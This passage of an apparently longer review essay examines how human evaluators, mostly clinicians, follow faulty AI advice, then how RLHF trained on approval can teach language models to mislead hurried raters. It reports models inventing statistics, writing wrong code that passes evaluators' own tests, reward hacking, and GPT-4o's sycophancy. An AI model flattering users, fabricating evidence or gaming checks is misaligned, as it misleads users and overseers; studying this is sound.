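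*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, tests a suspected cue on cases where the cue is present but points to the wrong answer. In the wolf example, this would mean collecting photographs of huskies in snow and checking whether the classifier labels them "wolf" more often than it does photographs without snow. The statistical test compares two proportions, much like the audit of approval rates.

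### Clinicians who follow a biased model

In the studies so far, people were judging a model. Clinicians who use one are trying to diagnose a patient, and may have less attention to spare for the model's faults. Jabbour and colleagues studied this situation in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that each clinician saw nine written cases, and that 226 clinicians received explanations with the AI's predictions while 231 did not.

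The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan explains that the team had trained it to predict age and then presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. The explanations, which were heatmaps of the chest X-ray, made the bias visible. The model trained to predict age highlighted collarbones and vertebrae instead of the lungs.

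Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The changes below are in percentage points from that baseline:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' performance far more than the standard models raised it. Heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and the researchers concluded that explanations did not protect clinicians from the bias.

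The evidence here was on the screen in each case, unlike in the loan example, where the file contains no sign of the bias, and many clinicians still followed the model. Jabbour's account is that a clinician has to understand what the model's explanation means. The task may also matter, since the students in the husky experiment had to say how the classifier told the animals apart, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose the patient. The trial measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many clinicians noticed the odd highlights and trusted the prediction anyway. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to recognise a pattern, and they might have followed an isolated error just as readily.

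Later work gives little reason to revise the result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were not significantly more accurate with an AI's predictions and heatmaps than with the predictions alone. Outside medicine, *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people deciding on their own chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI advised them, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

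The closest evidence on loans comes from an experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow advice from an AI that was not designed to be fair as from one that was. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still influenced those decisions.

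## Do expertise, training and warnings protect evaluators?

The clinicians and bankers who followed faulty advice in those experiments knew their own fields, so expertise clearly doesn't protect evaluators completely. Yet experts do sometimes see at a glance that something is wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when to trust them. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree, but report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

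They describe skilled intuition as recognition. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs they were using. According to Kahneman and Klein, this kind of skill develops only under two conditions:

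- The environment is regular enough that some observable cues reliably accompany the outcome.
- The person has had enough practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Long-term political events don't follow patterns regular enough for experts to learn, and experienced experts forecast them no better than people who read newspapers. Those experts may still feel sure of their forecasts, because confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, which is a poor guide to its quality. A language model can give a consistent account of a wrong answer, so an evaluator could easily feel sure of the answer just because the account is consistent.

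### What reviewers can learn from experience

Reviewing a model's output takes knowledge of the subject and a sense of when the model is likely to be wrong. A radiologist may be excellent at reading scans and have no skill at spotting a program's mistakes. Kahneman and Klein think that such uneven skill, which they call fractionated expertise, is the rule. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Physicians appear both on a list of professions with genuine expertise and on a list of those without it, because they are good at some of their tasks and poor at others. (Mathematicians appear only on the favourable list, though refereeing a proof is a different task from finding one.)

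The environment offers regular cues to some flaws but not others. People can learn to look for contradictions, but practice at reading outputs cannot teach them to recognise a flaw that leaves no trace in those outputs, such as a slightly stricter standard for one group of loan applicants. The useful cues may also change whenever the developer updates the model.

Feedback is usually the greater problem. A loan officer gets none on her refusals, and a bad loan she approves may take years to fail. If she hears nothing, she may conclude that her decisions were good. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for situations that teach people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician with hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the people he suspected.

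Kahneman and Klein recommend using an algorithm for loan decisions because few borrowers default, the signs of default are weak, and an algorithm can use weak evidence more consistently than a person. They want people to supervise it, but they warn that supervisors become passive when an algorithm is in charge. If a bank takes this advice, its loan officers' experience of assessing applicants may not have prepared them to supervise the algorithm.

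### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience in the underlying task helps. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

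| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists read mammograms almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so testing them only on those cases would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the mammograms wrong.

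The table compares wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so the differences do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If correct suggestions helped the radiologists, part of each difference comes from losing that help. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experienced radiologists, but a poor guide to how often it does so at work.

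Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and contained an artificially high number of AI errors. Still, the result suggests that when an AI fails to flag a cancer, it can lead an expert to miss it too.

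An AI that is right often enough can benefit patients overall, even when readers fail to catch its errors. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez counts among the strongest evidence of benefit, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

Dratsch and colleagues' figures also show why a reviewer may add little. If a share *e* of the suggestions is wrong, the most experienced radiologists' overall accuracy is

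(1 − *e*) × 82.3% + *e* × 45.5%

With *e* at 30%, as in the experiment's last 40 cases, this gives an accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 70% for a hospital that accepted every suggestion. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists would reach 80.5% and the AI alone 95%. This assumes that the radiologists would respond to each suggestion in the same way when errors were rarer, which nobody tested. Under that assumption, most of their errors would come from overruling correct suggestions.

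### Twenty hours of training

Training in AI might help evaluators when knowing the subject isn't enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

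All the physicians could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers. Physicians could earn points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

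Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The simple difference is 11.6 points, but the trial reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), which estimates the gap if the groups had been alike in the other factors included in the statistical model. Because the adjustment increased the gap, those factors must have slightly favoured the physicians who got the flawed advice. The same thing happened with the final diagnosis, which the groups got right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, a simple difference of 14.4 points and an adjusted one of 18.3.

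The 14-point loss probably understates the effect of reading a flawed recommendation, because only three of the six cases in the affected group had one. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so those who did may have lost more.

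The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Without the course, the physicians might have lost 14 points or 30.

Training people to be more suspicious could also backfire. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access did not benefit from much of what it got right. Nobody measured why, but more distrust would hardly have helped them. In signal detection terms, a course that makes physicians doubt every recommendation changes only their response bias. A useful course would have to raise their sensitivity, so that they doubted wrong recommendations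 more than right ones.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. A physician who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may also stop looking for alternatives, even though the error did not come from an automated system.

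The trial cannot answer this objection, because every recommendation came from ChatGPT. *Trust or Verify?* treats a larger gap in scores between the two groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap would look the same if physicians were equally gullible with human advice. The missing control group would receive exactly the same recommendations, right and wrong, under the name of a human expert. The researchers could then calculate

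effect of automation = loss from errors labelled as AI − loss from errors labelled as human

The effect of automation would be zero if physicians lost 14 points under either label, but 9 points if they lost only 5 under the human label. Adding a group that received no advice would show whether the flawed recommendations made physicians perform worse than they would have on their own.

Sánchez reports an experiment with roughly this design, in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, although the label may matter in some situations. Goulas and colleagues found that Greek teachers corrected less of an algorithm's marking error than of a colleague's, but only when the marking was too harsh.

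Physicians may accept a wrong diagnosis because they trust machines too much or because they are too easily swayed by any advice. The harm to the patient is the same, but the remedies differ. A reminder that machines make mistakes might help with the first problem. For the second, physicians need a habit of checking the patient's symptoms against any suggested diagnosis.

### A traffic light for each case

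After a general warning, evaluators still have to work out which outputs to doubt. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds, people who saw only predictions still tended to recommend the faulty model after a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a more specific intervention. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of the recommendations.

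This time all the physicians received the same errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged ratings from language models of three different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Physicians probably didn't improve by distrusting every recommendation, since they would then have lost the help of the correct ones. But the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large, and the trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one worked. I suspect it was the traffic light, because physicians could use it to see where to look.

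The cues also gave physicians new information. The researchers call them a nudge, which usually means a change in how people see their options, but a light based on three other models' opinions is more like a second opinion. Physicians may have examined the case more closely when the light was red, or they may have trusted the light instead of ChatGPT. The planted errors probably suited this method as well, because the other models had not made them. When several models share a mistake, the light could be green next to a wrong diagnosis.

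### Seeing the advice first

An evaluator who sees a model's answer first may interpret everything afterwards in its favour. Research on skin diagnosis suggests that the order matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its answers in plain language.

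The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points measured from the same baseline, the explanations would help laypeople on balance only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but medical students were more easily misled. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

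Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view, especially when the answer came with an explanation. This suggests a simple remedy, which researchers call cognitive forcing, of requiring evaluators to commit to an answer before they see the model's.

### Judging first

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested that remedy in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI that gradually broke down. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, although the researchers describe all the participants as physicians. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

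The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues predicted that judging first would help people reject bad advice. But in the final block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first rejected its advice and chose the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have given 50%.

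The result is weaker evidence against judging first than it appears. Scores varied widely within both groups, and with 24 people in each, a standard test of the difference in the final block alone gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The groups differed significantly in their pattern across all four blocks, but not in overall accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that judging first does harm, though it gives no sign that it helped. An AI that is always wrong is also an extreme case.

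The initial answers of the people who judged first did not become less accurate as the AI deteriorated, even in the final block, where the image did not match the sound. Their final answers did become less accurate, because they had often identified the heart sound correctly by themselves and then changed their answer to follow the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell during the experiment, although those answers were no less accurate than before.

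Giving way was a reasonable response to what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time without help, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If *h* is her accuracy and *r* the AI's, then

chance that the AI is right when they disagree = *r*(1 − *h*) / (*r*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *r*)*h*)

With the advertised accuracy of 96%, the AI would be right in 89% of disagreements, so she should usually defer. With its true accuracy, the answer soon changes:

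| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten cases | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (advertised) | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

Once the AI's accuracy had fallen to 60%, she would have done better to keep her own answer whenever she and the AI disagreed. But participants received no feedback on individual recordings, so they had no direct way to learn that the advertised accuracy was out of date. Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had become less reliable.

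When readers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, they create a record of disagreements that would not otherwise exist. A physician is unlikely to notice that she now disagrees with the AI five times in ten instead of three, but a hospital could count disagreements across all its staff. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers, with tools that track many cases, may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

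Letting people judge first may also preserve their skills in the long term. Sánchez reviews an observational study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began to use AI during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time after. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, relying on AI gradually removes the practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise.

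### Learning from contradictory evidence

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians failed to learn that an AI was wrong even though they received immediate feedback on each case. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

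The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians generally trusted the classification and struggled to learn from the results. In the second experiment, the drug did not work for anyone, and the physicians failed to realise that either.

Part of the difficulty is that the physicians' own choices affected what they saw. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 80% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 50% of the others. With 30 patients in each group, the expected numbers of recoveries are

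- "highly sensitive": 30 × (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%) = 18
- "less sensitive": 30 × (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20%) = 13.5

More of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, as the AI implied, but only because more of them got the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician would have to compare "highly sensitive" patients with the others separately among the treated and the untreated. This is a mild version of the typhoid doctor's problem, because acting on a false belief produces evidence that seems to confirm it.

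The feedback was quick but not clear in Kahneman and Klein's sense, because one patient's recovery provides very little information about a drug that works some of the time.

The experiments had no group that saw labels from another source, so they do not show that physicians trusted the labels because an AI had supplied them. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistake with similar labels that were not explicitly attributed to AI. This fits Zwaan and colleagues' view that the source of wrong information may matter less than the information itself.

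### Which explanations help radiologists?

A hospital could also change what the AI shows to its experts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats on 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

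Radiologists given the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those given the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their own figures give a different picture of what happened when the model was wrong:

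| Format | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 30.4% |

The ranges cover wrong diagnoses, whether their explanations were correct or incorrect. For the list, the figures count how often radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis that GPT-4 had ranked first. Radiologists who saw the list repeated the model's mistakes most often, even though listing alternatives is standard medical practice and should discourage people from settling on one answer too early. Those who saw the step-by-step argument were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis than those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation.

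The advantage of the step-by-step format may have come partly from GPT-4's own performance. Of only 20 cases, GPT-4 got four wrong when asked to reason in steps, five when it gave just a diagnosis, and seven when judged by the first item on its list. The radiologists in each group therefore had to resist different errors.

When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step argument no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists who saw the argument were right 94.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those who saw the list and 89.6% for those who saw the bare diagnosis. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have made the most difference. The step-by-step argument still did better in another of their analyses, which adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis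 and explanation were correct. The argument may therefore have helped radiologists recognise and use correct advice, but there is little sign that it helped them catch errors.

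## What happens when models are trained on human approval?

In the experiments described so far, evaluators' verdicts had no effect on the model. But developers also use people's verdicts to train models, so the qualities that win approval become more common in later outputs. If evaluators prefer answers that are fluent or agree with them, a model can win more approval without getting more answers right.

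### How approval becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate a model's responses or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings or choices.
3. The original model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

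Developers use a reward model because people could not rate all the responses that the last step requires. When people have chosen between pairs of responses, the reward model usually learns scores that fit this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%.

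Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities:

- Correctness is whether the output is right, which is what the developer wants.
- The human rating is whether a person, usually short of time, thinks it is right.
- The training reward is the cheap automatic substitute for the human rating.

Training directly increases only the training reward. Suppose a model gets half of a set of hard questions right, and argues well for 20% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The reward model cannot check the facts, so it gives a well-argued answer one point and any other answer none. Evaluators approve 80% of the well-argued answers and 40% of the others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what training does to each response:

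new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

Here *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If e^*β* is 16, the share of well-argued answers rises from 20% to 80%:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training reward | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that evaluators approve | 48% | 72% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approve (misses) | 48% | 72% |

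Anyone who judged this model by its approval ratings would think it had improved greatly. A reward that also favoured correct answers would have raised correctness too. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when *β* is small,

change in how common a behaviour is ≈ *β* × covariance between the behaviour and the reward

where the covariance is taken over the model's original responses. In the example, the reward has no covariance with being right and a positive one with arguing well. Training can also do little to amplify a behaviour that the model almost never shows, because there are so few examples to reward.

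### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF has this effect on real evaluators. In the reading task, a model was given a passage and a question, chose between two possible answers, and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for a difficult problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own test cases.

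The ground truth for the reading task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. Each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The reading task had two set-ups. In one, the reward model learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. In the other, it learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For the programming task, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule resembled how people had judged programs in a pilot study, where they mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between evaluators'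 verdicts and actual correctness.

The evaluators for the reading task were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had dropped recruits who did badly or were careless in a practice round. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

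| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Misses | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same questions.

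With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. A general willingness to approve cannot explain this. About half of the answers were right, so someone who approved everything would have been wrong only about half the time. (The researchers counted "unsure" as disapproval, which affects the exact figure.)

Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Nine of the ten programming evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model, but with so few people the increase was only just statistically significant.

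Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more coherent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

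Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test. One written after training passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was 100% confident in it, although the program passed only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on simple tests, which the model had learned to pass.

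As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and misses increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried to identify the wrong programs from the RLHF model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue.

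### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* because they wanted to build on it. Each of their trained models gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model that Wen and colleagues had started from already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

The training code turned out to cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o chose the right answer from the full passage more than 90% of the time, so it was reasonable to use it for this check. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't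 distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

A model in this position can rarely learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound correct, and the reward does not discourage it from inventing evidence. Chandna and colleagues consider these problems major bugs that make the training unlike normal RLHF.

They then reran the reading task with the general reward, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

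Because they had changed several things at once, they did another run that removed the passage text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy was barely better than guessing, so access to the text clearly mattered a great deal. But they had defined reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the intended task better) as accuracy falling while the reward rose, and that no longer happened.

Chandna and colleagues write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original experiment, but in this second run the hacking, as they defined it, disappeared while the text was still missing. The newer model or the revised instructions must have contributed to the difference. Chandna and colleagues' definition of hacking is also narrow. It seems likely that the reward rose in the second run while accuracy stayed near chance. If so, the model still earned a higher score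 without answering many more questions correctly, which is what worried Wen and colleagues.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the training code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, though they describe these cuts as less extreme than those in the reading task. The training code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

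### The dispute over realism

Wen and colleagues reply that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They argue that people with limited time cannot check a long text either, and that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage. They add that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the shortened passages.

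The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. A rater in a hurry may well judge an argument without checking its source, so a reward model without access to the source is a crude but recognisable imitation of that rater. The reply doesn't explain why the model being trained should have to answer questions about a text it had no access to. The rerun has the opposite weakness as an imitation of human feedback, because its reward model had the whole passage for every argument, and a rater with three minutes does not.

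The results still support a narrower finding, that when a model usually cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot detect whether an answer is right, training can produce wrong answers that people are more likely to accept. Shortening the passages creates that situation artificially, but a question beyond the model's ability could create it too. The human results still show how people responded to those outputs, but they are poor evidence of how often, or how strongly, ordinary RLHF has this effect.

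The critique weakens the programming result less, because the model received most problem descriptions in full and passing two easy tests is some evidence that a program works. But the result is based on only ten evaluators, and nobody has established how much the length limits contributed to it.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, but through feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgements of people hired to rate responses.

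### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. It made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

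OpenAI's training combined several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The update added another based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

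Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Its standard test sets generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions had been more reliable than those signals. Some testers had worried about a change in tone and style, but none had explicitly reported sycophancy.

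The user trial measured approval, and the new training signal also came from approval. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. The testers used a different standard, comparing the model with OpenAI's written account of how it should behave. Their finding the fault doesn't show that expert intuition is better than measurement, because a test designed to detect sycophancy might have found it more reliably.

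OpenAI promised to add such tests, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

### Why approval favours agreement

Users may prefer a response that does them no good. Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that AI models endorsed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than human respondents did. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the responses higher in quality and were keener to use the model again, according to Cheng's 2025 preprint of the study. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward sycophancy.

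Shapira and colleagues looked for the same preference in reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

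On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher than agreement. To test the effect of stronger optimisation, the researchers had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

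Whether agreement gets the higher reward depends on how strongly people prefer it, as well as how often. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of responses, each with one that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. In nine pairs, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing response. In the tenth, where the mistake is obviously dangerous, only 5% do. The reward model works with log-odds, and their average is

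(9 × ln(0.55/0.45) + ln(0.05/0.95)) / 10 ≈ −0.11

The negative result means that the reward favours correction on average, even though most raters preferred agreement in nine pairs out of ten. A few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. This helps only if raters recognise the dangerous mistake, and they may not if they share it.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. Someone who asks a question based on a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater may recognise the mistake. They have not tested this, but it would help explain the GPT-4o case, since a thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who wrote the message. They also propose reducing the reward when a response endorses a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making the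 model more sycophantic. This would require a program that reliably recognises such endorsements, which is difficult when a response only hints at agreement.

### Sycophancy in current models

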